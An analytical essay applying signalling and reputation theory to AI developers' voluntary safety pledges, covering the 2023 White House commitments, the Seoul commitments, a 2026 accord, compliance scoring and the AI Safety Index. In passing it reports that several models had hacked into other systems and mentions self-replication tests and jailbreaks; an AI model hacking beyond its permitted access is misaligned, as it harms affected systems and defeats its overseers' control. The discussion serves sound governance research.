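# How public statements and reputation affect AI governance and developers' safety commitments

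## How a promise or a warning becomes believable

Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence, and the governments that oversee them, often make public statements about safety. A company pledges to test its models before release, warns that the technology could cause a catastrophe, or announces that it is holding a product back. A government promises rules, or assures a rival state that its own AI programme is under control. Many of these statements are not legally binding. Their effect depends on whether listeners believe them, and listeners usually have few good ways to check. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem for decades as signalling and reputation, mostly in the cases of job applicants and military threats, and much of their work also applies to AI.

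Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Several have published a safety framework, which sets out how the developer tests its most capable models and what it does if they prove dangerous. These frameworks rely on if-then commitments. For example, if a model can seriously help someone build a biological weapon, the developer will withhold it until stronger safeguards are in place. Such a promise is a voluntary commitment when no law requires the company to make or keep it.

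Safety statements have several audiences. Governments decide whether to regulate and whose products to buy. Customers choose a supplier, recruits choose an employer, and investors want to know what caution will cost them. Rival developers' willingness to spend time on safety may depend on whether others are doing the same. All of these audiences want to know the developer's type, a hidden trait such as whether it would give up revenue for safety. A signal is a statement or act from which they infer it. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) applies this idea to how AI developers convey that their work is good for society. It uses the idea broadly, so silences and visible conduct count as well as press releases, and a company cannot choose which of them its audience finds informative.

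### Cheap talk and the price of a signal

The simplest signal is an assertion. Game theorists call it cheap talk if it is as easy to make insincerely as sincerely. *Lecture 4* of an MIT course (Wolitzky, 2024) covers the textbook case, defining cheap-talk games as signalling games in which the message itself has no effect on payoffs. Every such game has a "babbling equilibrium", in which the message carries no information and the listener ignores it. Some games have no other equilibrium, including those in which the speaker wants the same response whatever the truth is. A developer that declares its commitment to safety is close to that position, because careful and careless developers both want the audience to think they are careful, and either can publish the declaration.

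Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject both the view that talk is always worthless and the view that it generally leads to efficient outcomes. Talk can inform when the interests of speaker and listener overlap. If one developer tells another about a method of theft that works against both of them, the second has little reason to be suspicious. Warnings about AI may sometimes be informative for the same reason, since a catastrophe would hurt the speaker too, but the overlap is rarely complete. A developer that warns that its product is dangerously powerful also tells investors that it is powerful, and may invite regulation that smaller competitors find harder to bear. So even an honest and correct warning can reveal very little about the speaker's type.

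An action can distinguish sincere actors from insincere ones when words cannot, if it is harder for the insincere to take. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) considers an employer who can see an applicant's education but not their productivity. Education distinguishes the applicants only if productive ones can get it with less money, time or effort. Otherwise, all applicants facing the same wage offers would choose the same amount of education. When an actor can only send a signal or not send it, the signal distinguishes the sincere only if being believed is worth the money, time or effort of sending it for a sincere actor but not for an insincere one.

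Suppose that being believed is worth 10 to any developer, and that developers can signal that they are careful by passing an outside audit. The audit costs a careful developer 4, mostly in staff time. It costs a careless one 14, because everything the auditors would find must be fixed first. The careful developer gains 10 − 4 = 6 from the audit, so it submits to one. The careless developer would get 10 − 14 = −4, so it does not. An audience that trusts only audited developers will then see its beliefs confirmed each round, which is what Spence meant by an equilibrium.

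The audit stops distinguishing the two developers if it costs too little or too much relative to the benefit of being believed. If auditors become lenient and the careless developer can pass at a cost of 8, both developers will take the audit. Both will also take a strict audit if the benefit rises to 15, perhaps because a large government contract depends on being believed. The careless developer will then be willing to pay 14. Passing might make that developer careful if the repairs last, but not if the audit only demands a tidy appearance on the day. If the audit costs the careful developer 12 and the benefit is 10, neither developer will take it, so the lack of an audit won't show which one is careless.

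In Spence's own example, many different hurdles sort workers equally well. Workers in one group are worth 1 to the employer and workers in the other are worth 2, and y units of education cost the first group y and the second y/2. If the employer pays 2 to everyone with at least y\* units and 1 to everyone else, any y\* between 1 and 2 separates the groups perfectly. A higher hurdle conveys no more information and leaves the productive group poorer. The audit's severity could vary in the same way. At three quarters of its severity, it would cost the two developers 3 and 10.5 and still separate them. At double severity, it would cost them 8 and 28, separate them no better, and take most of the careful developer's gain. A developer's complaint about the burden of a safety test therefore doesn't prove carelessness, since some tests may cost more than is needed to get the information they provide.

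### Four kinds of costly signal

A costly signal is a statement or act that costs an insincere sender more than a sincere one, or that becomes costly if the sender backs down. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways a state can bear such costs, tying its hands and sinking costs. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that this distinction rests on two separate questions: whether the sender bears the cost now or later, and whether the cost depends on what the sender does afterwards. Combining the answers gives four kinds of cost. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner found AI examples of all four in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief for CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University.

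Tying hands means making a public promise that brings a penalty if the sender later breaks it. A sender who keeps the promise loses nothing. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, traces the idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who in the 1950s was looking for a way for the United States to credibly threaten war over distant interests. The penalty is often an audience cost, which voters, customers, staff or allies impose on the sender. CSET's AI example is a public commitment to test and evaluate models.

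The sender bears sunk costs at the outset and cannot recover them, whatever it does later. CSET's example is large investments in testing facilities. Installment costs come later and are spread over time, and the sender bears them whether or not it follows through. CSET's examples are continuing verification of AI systems and tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centres. Reducible costs also come at the outset, but the sender can recover them through its later conduct. CSET's example is investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can follow. A developer that pays for interpretability today recovers part of the expense if it later carries out the safety checks it promised, because interpretability makes those checks easier.

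Real signals mix these kinds, and classifying them is partly a matter of judgement. Quek gives the example of an American nuclear base on an ally's soil, which has a sunk cost for construction and installment costs for maintenance. A testing facility similarly has a sunk cost for construction and installment costs for salaries. It could also count as a reducible cost, because a developer that intends to test its models would have to pay for a facility anyway, and the money is wasted only if the developer never uses it.

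Quek's treatment of installments is especially relevant to announcements. A state that announces a base has promised to spend money but has not yet spent it. If nothing prevents the state from stopping halfway, its audience should discount the signal, and the state may also need to tie its hands by attaching a penalty to abandoning the payments. The same discount applies to a developer that promises to fund safety research for several years, because it can still decide not to spend the money.

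Signalling reveals what kind of developer is making a promise, while commitment changes the developer's incentives. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with separating the two, which earlier writers had often confused. Money already spent can reveal that a developer cares about safety, but it does not by itself hold the developer to its course next year, as tying its hands can. A credible commitment is a promise that the audience expects the promiser to keep, regardless of good character, because keeping it will still be in the promiser's interest or breaking it will be impossible.

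Quek tested how people respond to these costs in four survey experiments, one for each kind of cost, with 1,707 American adults. Participants read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z left a disputed territory, and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

| Kind of cost | Average rating, no cost | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
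|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For three of the four kinds, a small cost did not add to credibility, and ratings fell slightly, though not by a statistically significant amount. Quek takes this as support for Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal may reveal a lack of resolve. Only reducible costs helped at both levels. Installments were the weakest. Even the high cost did not significantly improve on no cost, which fits the idea that people discount costs due later. The wording of the zero-cost version differed between experiments, so comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows.

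These participants were members of the public judging an imaginary war threat, and they were told the cost as a number. A regulator reading a safety framework must first work out whether it costs the developer anything. There is still some evidence that officials respond similarly to the public. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, by Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, surveyed members of the Israeli parliament and found that both sunk costs and tied hands shaped their assessments of resolve, as they did the public's. However, Quek cites Marc Trachtenberg's historical study of a dozen great-power crises, which found little sign that audience costs played a crucial role in any of them.

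People may also trust a promise more because it took effort to make, even when the effort is not evidence of sincerity. Bradley (2024), in *Real-effort and Communication*, ran an experiment in which some promises took more effort to send than others. Recipients trusted the laborious promises more often, but their senders were not significantly more trustworthy. This is what one would expect if the effort was equally hard for sincere and insincere senders. A long and visibly laborious safety document could impress readers in the same way, but it is evidence of a developer's care only if a careless developer would have found it harder to produce.

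CSET also cautions that commercial actors may think about costs differently from governments, or from companies in other sectors and countries. Its case studies include the release of large language models, among them Anthropic's delayed release of its chatbot Claude. Officials in Washington may see a sacrifice in what a company considers an ordinary product decision, or may see an ordinary product decision in what the company considers a sacrifice.

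### Reputation as a repeated game

Spence deliberately left reputation out of his model. Job seekers enter the market too rarely to profit from a name for honesty, and he noted that the cost of the signal does for them what reputation does for more prominent senders. Frontier developers are prominent senders. They repeatedly release models to much the same customers, watched by the same governments, so they can acquire a reputation, which consists of the expectations an audience forms from their past conduct.

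The standard way to model this is as a repeated game. In every period in which the audience trusts it, the developer earns an extra v. By breaking its promise it can collect a one-off gain g. With probability p the audience notices the breach, and from the next period on it withdraws its trust for good. The developer weighs each period at a fraction δ of the one before, so the future trust it stands to lose is worth δv + δ²v + δ³v and so on, which adds up to δv/(1 − δ). The developer keeps its promise if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

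p · δ · v / (1 − δ) ≥ g

When v = 2, δ = 0.9 and g = 10, a developer whose audience is certain to notice a breach would lose 18 and gain 10 by breaking its promise, so it keeps its word. If the audience has only a 50 per cent chance of noticing, the expected loss falls to 9 and the developer breaks its promise, even though its character, customers and plans have not changed. For the developer to keep its promise, the chance of detection must be at least about 56 per cent.

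| Case | Expected loss | Gain from breaking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1, v = 2, δ = 0.9 | 18 | 10 | kept |
| p = 0.5 | 9 | 10 | broken |
| p = 1, but the gain doubles | 18 | 20 | broken |
| p = 1, but δ falls to 0.8 | 8 | 10 | broken |
| p = 0.5, but trust is worth twice as much (v = 4) | 18 | 10 | kept |

When developers expect the race to have a single winner, their safety promises become less believable for two reasons. They gain more from cutting corners, because a few months' lead could decide the race. Their future reputation also matters less to them, because a loser will have no business left to protect and a winner may no longer need anyone's trust. If there is a one-in-five chance in each period that the race ends and takes the value of reputation with it, the effective δ falls from 0.9 to 0.72, and the expected loss shrinks from 18 to about 5, even with perfect detection.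 Whether AI development is such a race is disputed, but the promise's credibility depends on what the developer believes. A developer that expects to share the market with several others for decades has ordinary commercial reasons to protect its reputation.

A developer under such pressure may have been sincere when it made the promise. Rosenstock, citing work by Amanda Askell and colleagues, describes responsible development as a prisoner's dilemma, in which even developers who would prefer that everyone be careful have reason to cut back if care takes extra resources. The developer may have been able to keep its promise at g = 10 but not at g = 20. The practical result for the audience is the same whether or not the developer lied, but a prisoner's dilemma calls for a remedy that binds its rivals too.

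The formula also assumes that the audience will punish a breach for every period in the sum. If customers forgive after three periods, the developer in the first row loses only about 4.9 and breaks its promise even though everyone is watching. With these numbers, customers would have to stay away for eight periods to prevent the breach, and some audiences will not avoid the best product on the market for that long. But endless punishment leaves no way to repair an honest failure. Rosenstock and Cailin O'Connor modelled a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which players who defect can apologise. Cooperation could evolve there if apologising insincerely lowered a player's payoff or was hard to do convincingly, and if the same players met often enough for the apology to matter.

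### Broken, revised and unbreakable promises

The value of p depends on how closely anyone watches and on how the developer words its promise. An outsider can catch a company breaking a promise like "We will test every new model for help with biological weapons before release, and publish the results within thirty days." But hardly any conduct would contradict "We will devote appropriate resources to safety," so p is close to zero for that promise however many inspectors are at work. A developer may have a good reason for vague wording, such as not yet knowing what a sensible test would look like, but the wording still gives the audience almost nothing to hold the developer to.

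A developer breaks a promise when it acts against wording still in force, and revises one when it openly changes the wording before acting differently. The two deserve different verdicts because knowledge about AI risk moves quickly, a test designed two years ago may turn out to measure the wrong thing, and a developer that can never amend its rules will promise very little. Rigidity has a drawback in the original setting too, since Fearon's analysis suggests, as Quek reports, that tying hands brings a greater risk of war than sinking costs does.

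But a revision can also have the same effect as a breach. A developer that deletes a rule shortly before it would have stopped a release gets most of g, and may do only a fraction of the damage to its reputation that a breach would. So it matters when the developer made the revision, whether it gave notice and explained itself, and whether the new rule would have stopped anything that the old one would have. It also matters whether the original text reserved a right to revise, because an audience that took such a text for an unconditional promise partly misread it.

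An organisation's daily practice can also depart from a promise that remains its formal policy, a gap sociologists call decoupling. This can happen without anyone lying, because the staff who drafted a safety policy may have been sincere while the staff who decide on release dates answer to different managers and targets. Rosenstock makes this point about ethical principles, which may honestly express what their writers intend and still be useless as a guide to what the company will do.

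Safetywashing, a narrower charge, means presenting work or policy as a gain in safety when it is not one. The word is modelled on "greenwashing", its environmental counterpart, and research on greenwashing suggests how one might measure the gap between talk and practice. Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki (2026), in *Same Firms, Different Verdicts*, measured this gap for 200 large European companies in energy, materials, industry and utilities, using 2023 data. They measured talk by each company's grade from CDP, an organisation that scores climate disclosures, and practice by its greenhouse-gas emissions relative to revenue. They then put both on a common scale within each sector and subtracted one from the other.

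The gap was 0.78 wider (on a measure with a standard deviation of 1.27) among companies in flagship stock indices such as the FTSE 100 and the DAX 40. It was narrower among companies that used more renewable energy or put more of their investment into environmental projects. Both are expensive, so this agrees with Spence's condition. Several forms of oversight showed no useful association with the gap, including financial analyst coverage and outside validation of a company's climate targets, which is very different from auditing its conduct.

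I would be wrong to lean on these numbers for causes.

The study covers a single year, and companies whose practice already matched their talk may have been more inclined to buy renewable energy. The result also depends partly on the measure used. When Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki replaced the CDP grade with an environmental score from the data company LSEG, for the same 200 companies, the effect of index membership disappeared but the effect of renewable energy remained. This measurement problem is worse for anyone who accuses an AI developer of safetywashing, because safety has no agreed measure comparable to the tonnes of carbon dioxide used in this study.

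Rosenstock proposes three questions to ask about any signal of good intent, one of which is how easily a developer can fake it. A gazelle can show a predator that it is fast by leaping high, which a slow gazelle cannot do, whereas harmless frogs copy the bright colours of poisonous ones. Published principles are easier to fake than an audit with real access, though an audit may become easier to fake if the developer selects, pays and briefs the auditor. True statements can also mislead, as when a company reports the benchmark on which its model does well and omits a related one on which it does badly.

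The meaning of a public statement can also depend on its context. A developer may postpone a release out of caution, because it is short of computing power, or because the product is unfinished, and the announcement can read the same in each case. A regulator may take a warning as a sign of responsibility, and an investor may see it as a claim to technical leadership. A developer that knows this can use the same warning to appeal to both.

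Finally, signals often become less informative once someone starts to reward them. Rosenstock connects this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy, describes an example from online freelance platforms, where workers could state, at no cost, how many hours a week they had free. At first this helped employers find people who would accept a job. Researchers later found that 88.6 per cent of workers had declared themselves available for thirty hours or more, however busy they were, and that those workers accepted invitations barely more often than the rest. Something similar may happen to safety frameworks. The first developer to publish one reveals something about itself, but once every developer has one, only the differences between them are informative. Technology can also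 make a signal less informative. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* raises this concern about job applications and business pitches, which generative AI makes much easier to produce, and the same concern could apply to a polished safety document.

Rosenstock doubts that outsiders should put most of their effort into extracting commitments and making them credible. Everyone wants the benefit of a commitment without having to honour it, and outsiders may be unable to demand one or, when the task is technically complex, to judge whether a developer has met it. She suggests also looking at what developers reveal in the ordinary course of business, and at practices such as allowing audits, which are more closely tied to the conduct people care about.

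## Safety pledges made to governments, and how companies scored on them

AI companies have made three prominent sets of safety promises to governments: eight commitments to the White House in 2023, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and a one-page accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. All three are voluntary, so a company that breaks one risks little beyond its reputation. The chance that anyone notices a breach depends on how exact the wording is, whether there is a deadline, and who can check compliance.

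| | White House commitments | Seoul commitments | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signed | July 2023 | May 2024 | September 2026 |
| Companies | 7, later 16 | 16, later 20 | 6 |
| Main promise | Eight commitments, from testing models to marking AI-generated images | Publish a safety framework with risk thresholds, and follow it | Four layers of controls and audits |
| Deadline | Immediate effect, no dated steps | Paris summit, February 2025 | None reported |
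| Who can check | Nobody appointed | Readers of the frameworks; governments, if a company tells them more | An outside auditor or evaluator working with each company |
| Penalty for failure | None | None | None |

### What the companies promised

Seven companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised to red-team their models, which means deliberately attacking them to find dangerous behaviour, and to share what they learned about risks with governments and other companies. They also promised to guard model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model without its owner's safeguards. The other commitments were to reward outsiders who reported flaws, help people recognise AI-generated sound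 and images, disclose their models' abilities and limits, study the harm AI might do to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change. The promises were to last until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the scope of the pledges changed between the first two rounds. The July text covered models more powerful overall than the industry's best at the time, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, while the September text covered models more powerful than the signing company's own best. Read literally, the July pledges didn't cover a company's new model if it was slightly weaker than a rival's.

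Within a year, the pledges' loose wording was making it harder to show that a company had fallen short. In *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, an anniversary review by the news outlet Transformer, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman judged that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, often weakly. The companies had promised incentives for outsiders to report vulnerabilities. Google, Microsoft and Meta ran such "bug bounty" programmes but excluded jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Stein-Perlman thought that even programmes with such gaps arguably complied. The commitment to test whether a model could copy itself was more specific, which made a shortfall easier to find. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to run that test, though Meta replied that it assessed its models for autonomous cyber capabilities,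 which one could consider a precursor.

The Seoul commitments are more exact. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, lists eight promises, and the central ones form an if-then commitment. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without further measures, and to explain how it would keep risks below them and what it would do if a model reached one. If it could not keep the risk below the threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. Each company also promised to publish all this in a safety framework by the next summit, in France, so anyone could check whether it met the deadline.

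The companies kept much discretion. They choose their own thresholds, with input from their home governments "as appropriate". They can withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, though they should then share more with trusted parties such as governments. They must explain how outsiders take part in assessing them, "if at all", so a company could comply by saying that none do. A company may also change its approach if it announces the change and gives reasons. This provision covers how a company meets the commitments, and is harder to read as permission to drop the thresholds themselves.

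Governments did not say what they would do if a company failed. Four major developers had agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023 to open their systems to testing before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access. Computer Weekly therefore had reason to ask the UK's technology department, for *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), when it would push for mandatory rules. The department answered that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". It was welcoming a new promise a few weeks after the press reported that companies had yet to keep an older one, which can't have led companies to expect a large penalty for breaking the new one.

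The September 2026 accord deals more with companies' internal procedures than with particular risks. Under the terms quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their makers intend) during training and use, and has controls for cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats. The controls should also stop models from hacking into other systems, as several had recently done. An internal team checks that the controls work, and so does an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee receives the auditors' reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

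This is the only one of the three pledges that gives an outside auditor a standing role in every company, but the auditor's powers are unclear. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that there is no common or government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing, and that the companies will meet regularly to work out standards. The auditor reports to the board committee, so the public may never learn of a bad result unless someone publishes it. The reported terms also include nothing like Seoul's thresholds, so an auditor could confirm that every control works as intended even if the company intends to take large risks.

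The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. All but xAI had already signed both earlier pledges. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting without signing, although Microsoft had signed in 2023 and 2024. His not signing is weak evidence about Microsoft, since the White House may have wanted only certain signatures.

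President Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described it as only "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks credited Trump's leadership with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety. The accord's text is compatible with both readings. It states that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps" in law, whereas the 2023 commitments were explicitly a stopgap until regulation arrived.

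### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues carried out the most thorough check of the 2023 pledge. They divided its eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and scored all 16 signatories on each one. A company got one point if its own public documents up to 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses did not count. The team collected each company's main documents by hand, then used an AI search tool to look for others.

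Scoring the companies took a lot of interpretation. In the seventh commitment, for example, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with abuse of a product, but the text doesn't define an empowered team. Wang and colleagues decided that a company must explicitly identify such a team and indicate in its documents that the team has adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Two of the researchers scored each company separately, giving a source and a quotation for every score, and the whole team settled disagreements. Only Google and Inflection earned the point. Both had made trust and safety assessments part of their pre-launch process and authorised their teams to use a full range of tools against malicious users.

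The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 75.6 per cent, compared with about half if they had awarded points at random at the study's average rate. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the ambiguity of the commitments. If two careful readers with a shared rubric often disagree about whether a company has kept its word, a customer or a senator will find it even harder to judge.

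The average score was 52 per cent in the version Wang and colleagues published in October 2025, compared with 53 per cent in their first version. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Amazon and Meta each scored 67. Nine companies scored between 37 and 53 per cent, and Apple scored lowest with 13.

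Results differed even more between commitments than between companies. The average score for securing model weights was 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, each meeting two of the three indicators. Only Anthropic indicated that it had a programme against insider threats. The average score for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34 per cent. Eight companies scored zero, which is surprising because such rewards work only if outsiders know about them.

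Some of the high scores mean little. Companies averaged 92 per cent on marking AI-generated sound and images, largely because those that made no audio or image models received the points automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 84 per cent. All 16 companies got a point for joining a forum for sharing information, because all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the institute access to their models.

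These scores measure what companies disclosed, so they can understate or overstate what companies did. A company may guard its weights closely and publish nothing about it. Wang and colleagues accept this, and note that only the commitment on public reporting included a promise to disclose anything. A full description of a company's security could even help a thief. They also gave credit for constructive steps when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some of the exploitation there.

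They reply that disclosure is part of being accountable. The companies made these promises in public, with much ceremony, and have spoken in favour of transparency, so the public record is a fair basis for judging them. Each company can also raise its own score by publishing more. At least one company met each of the weight-security indicators, which suggests that the others could reveal something without helping anyone steal the weights.

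The reply is a good point about accountability, since a promise that nobody can check does little to restrain a company. But a zero is not evidence of a breach. All eleven companies that scored zero on weight security may have been negligent, but it is also possible that several did not disclose their security measures and a few develop hardly any models and so have little to steal. The 52 per cent is closer to the share of promises an outsider could confirm than to the share companies kept.

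The scores also cannot show whether the pledge changed companies' behaviour. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 per cent and the September group 45 per cent. The July group had slightly longer to publish documents, but both had more than 15 months, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business already fitted the commitments better. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which companies also do to sell their models. Separating the effect of a pledge from what companies would have done anyway requires knowing their practices before they signed. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that companies publish a report, for example six months after signing, that states what they did for each commitment and whether they did it because of the commitment.

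They also recommend more exact wording, and commitments tailored to what each company actually does. The 2026 accord partly follows the second recommendation, since it is addressed to a handful of companies at or near the frontier. It does less to make the wording exact. Its signatories agree to "empower" an internal team, the same verb that caused problems in 2023, when Google was the only one of them to earn the point. The new team at least has a defined job, checking that the controls work.

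### Who met the Seoul deadline

The Seoul pledge is easier to score, because a company either has a published framework or does not. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has kept count, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve companies with one in March 2025. The number of signatories had risen to twenty by then, because Nvidia, Magic AI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai joined days before the Paris summit that February, as MLex (2025) reported.

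The count was still twelve in December 2025, when METR listed Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Ten of these were among the original sixteen signatories. The other six original signatories were missing from the list: IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu, a Chinese company now called Z.ai. MiniMax and 01.ai were also missing. Some of the twelve may have missed the February deadline by a few weeks, since the earlier count was made in March, but the eight missing companies still had nothing listed ten months after the deadline.

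A company without a framework may not be acting in bad faith. The commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company without such a model could say that it has nothing to write rules for. That defence is stronger for IBM than for Mistral or Z.ai, which compete to build leading models. But all of them could have made the same argument in May 2024, when they signed a commitment to publish a framework.

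The count of published frameworks also offers some evidence that a pledge can change conduct. Several companies had published one before the Seoul summit, and twelve had by the month after the deadline. The total then stopped growing for the rest of 2025. This is what one would expect if the deadline and the public list of names put pressure on companies, and if the pressure faded once the deadline had passed without consequences for those that missed it. The pledge may not explain the whole increase, because European regulation was approaching in the same months. It also cannot explain the earliest frameworks. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), a report on its own progress issued just before the Paris summit, dates the company's framework to December 2023, five months before Seoul.

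Under the Seoul text, companies promised to publish their frameworks, and it should also be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which experts grade developers, is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology. Its reviewers examined the frameworks' content and found that companies rarely state their thresholds as quantities, so the public has little basis for judging what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards.

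The reviewers also found it hard to tell who could stop a release. OpenAI's leadership can overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group. Google DeepMind has not made clear which internal body could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. Meta's framework gives the board no stated power over such decisions. xAI had no defined decision-maker and no advisory, audit or oversight body, so the reviewers considered its thresholds "effectively non-binding". Four developers had also weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do, although the Seoul promise to withhold a model whose risks nobody can reduce has no exception for competition.

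Defenders of the frameworks could fairly argue that qualitative risk thresholds are better than falsely precise ones, because nobody yet knows how to reliably quantify the risk of an AI-assisted attack. This is a weaker defense of an unclear chain of command, since a company can write down who has the authority to stop a launch without any new science.

### How the AI Safety Index grades developers

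The Future of Life Institute publishes its index about twice a year. Competition may reward profit over safety, and the institute says it wants to counter this by making companies comparable, "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". In the terms of the repeated-game model, it is trying to raise both the chance that someone notices poor conduct and the penalty when they do.

The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June from company documents, research papers, safety tests and the press. They also sent each company a survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded each company from A to F in the areas they knew. The standards are meant to be absolute, so in principle every company could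 get an A, or every company could fail. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator within an area. The institute averages the experts' grades for each area and then averages the six area grades.

| Company | Overall (score) | Winter 2025 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
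| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
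| Mistral | F (0.33) | not graded | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

"Existential safety" refers to whether a developer is preparing for AI systems at least as capable as people and has a credible plan for keeping control of them. Even the three leaders scored poorly in this category. Companies got their best grades for information sharing, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding that publishing a document is relatively easy.

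Small differences in the table deserve little attention. OpenAI fell from C+ to C with a score of 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. The institute added indicators on major safety incidents and military use in this edition, and one expert joined the panel, so a company's grade can change even if its conduct doesn't. But no plausible change of weights would close the gap between 2.66 and 0.33.

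A company that scores badly could object to two of the ten indicators for information sharing. One is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. The other is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe, a policy that a careful developer might think is mistaken. These indicators mix a company's conduct with its attitude to the institute and its goals, but they cannot explain the failing grades in the other five areas.

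The institute cannot verify what companies report and has to assume that official documents are true, a weakness that Wang and colleagues also acknowledged in their own work. But its index also uses press investigations and whistleblower accounts, which Wang and colleagues left out, and these can count against a company whose official policies look good. For example, the reviewers noted that Meta's whistleblower protection policy was reasonable on paper, while the company was actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. A study restricted to company documents would have missed this decoupling between policy and practice.

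There is little evidence that grades change what companies do. The most promising example is Meta, which rose from sixth to fourth after it published a more detailed framework and ran more tests, both of which the index rewards. But the institute itself links the year's new and fuller frameworks to approaching US and EU legal deadlines, which Meta would have had to prepare for whatever its grade.

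Other developers moved in the opposite direction. xAI, which had taken part in every survey since the first edition, did not return this one, and its grade fell from a D to an F in the same round. The three top-ranked companies presumably value their position, yet they were among the four that weakened their promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) treated that retreat as the main news of the report, but this bad publicity came only after the companies had made the changes.

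Grades may work more slowly, through the people who use them. Wang and colleagues cite Kogen's (2024) study of an older ranking that scores technology and telecommunications companies on their respect for users' rights. Kogen read the organisers' internal documents, interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 civil-society groups, and concluded that the ranking strengthened campaigners' position by giving them clear, newsworthy information. An AI grade could similarly help a legislator or a job applicant, even if no developer ever changed a policy to improve its grade.

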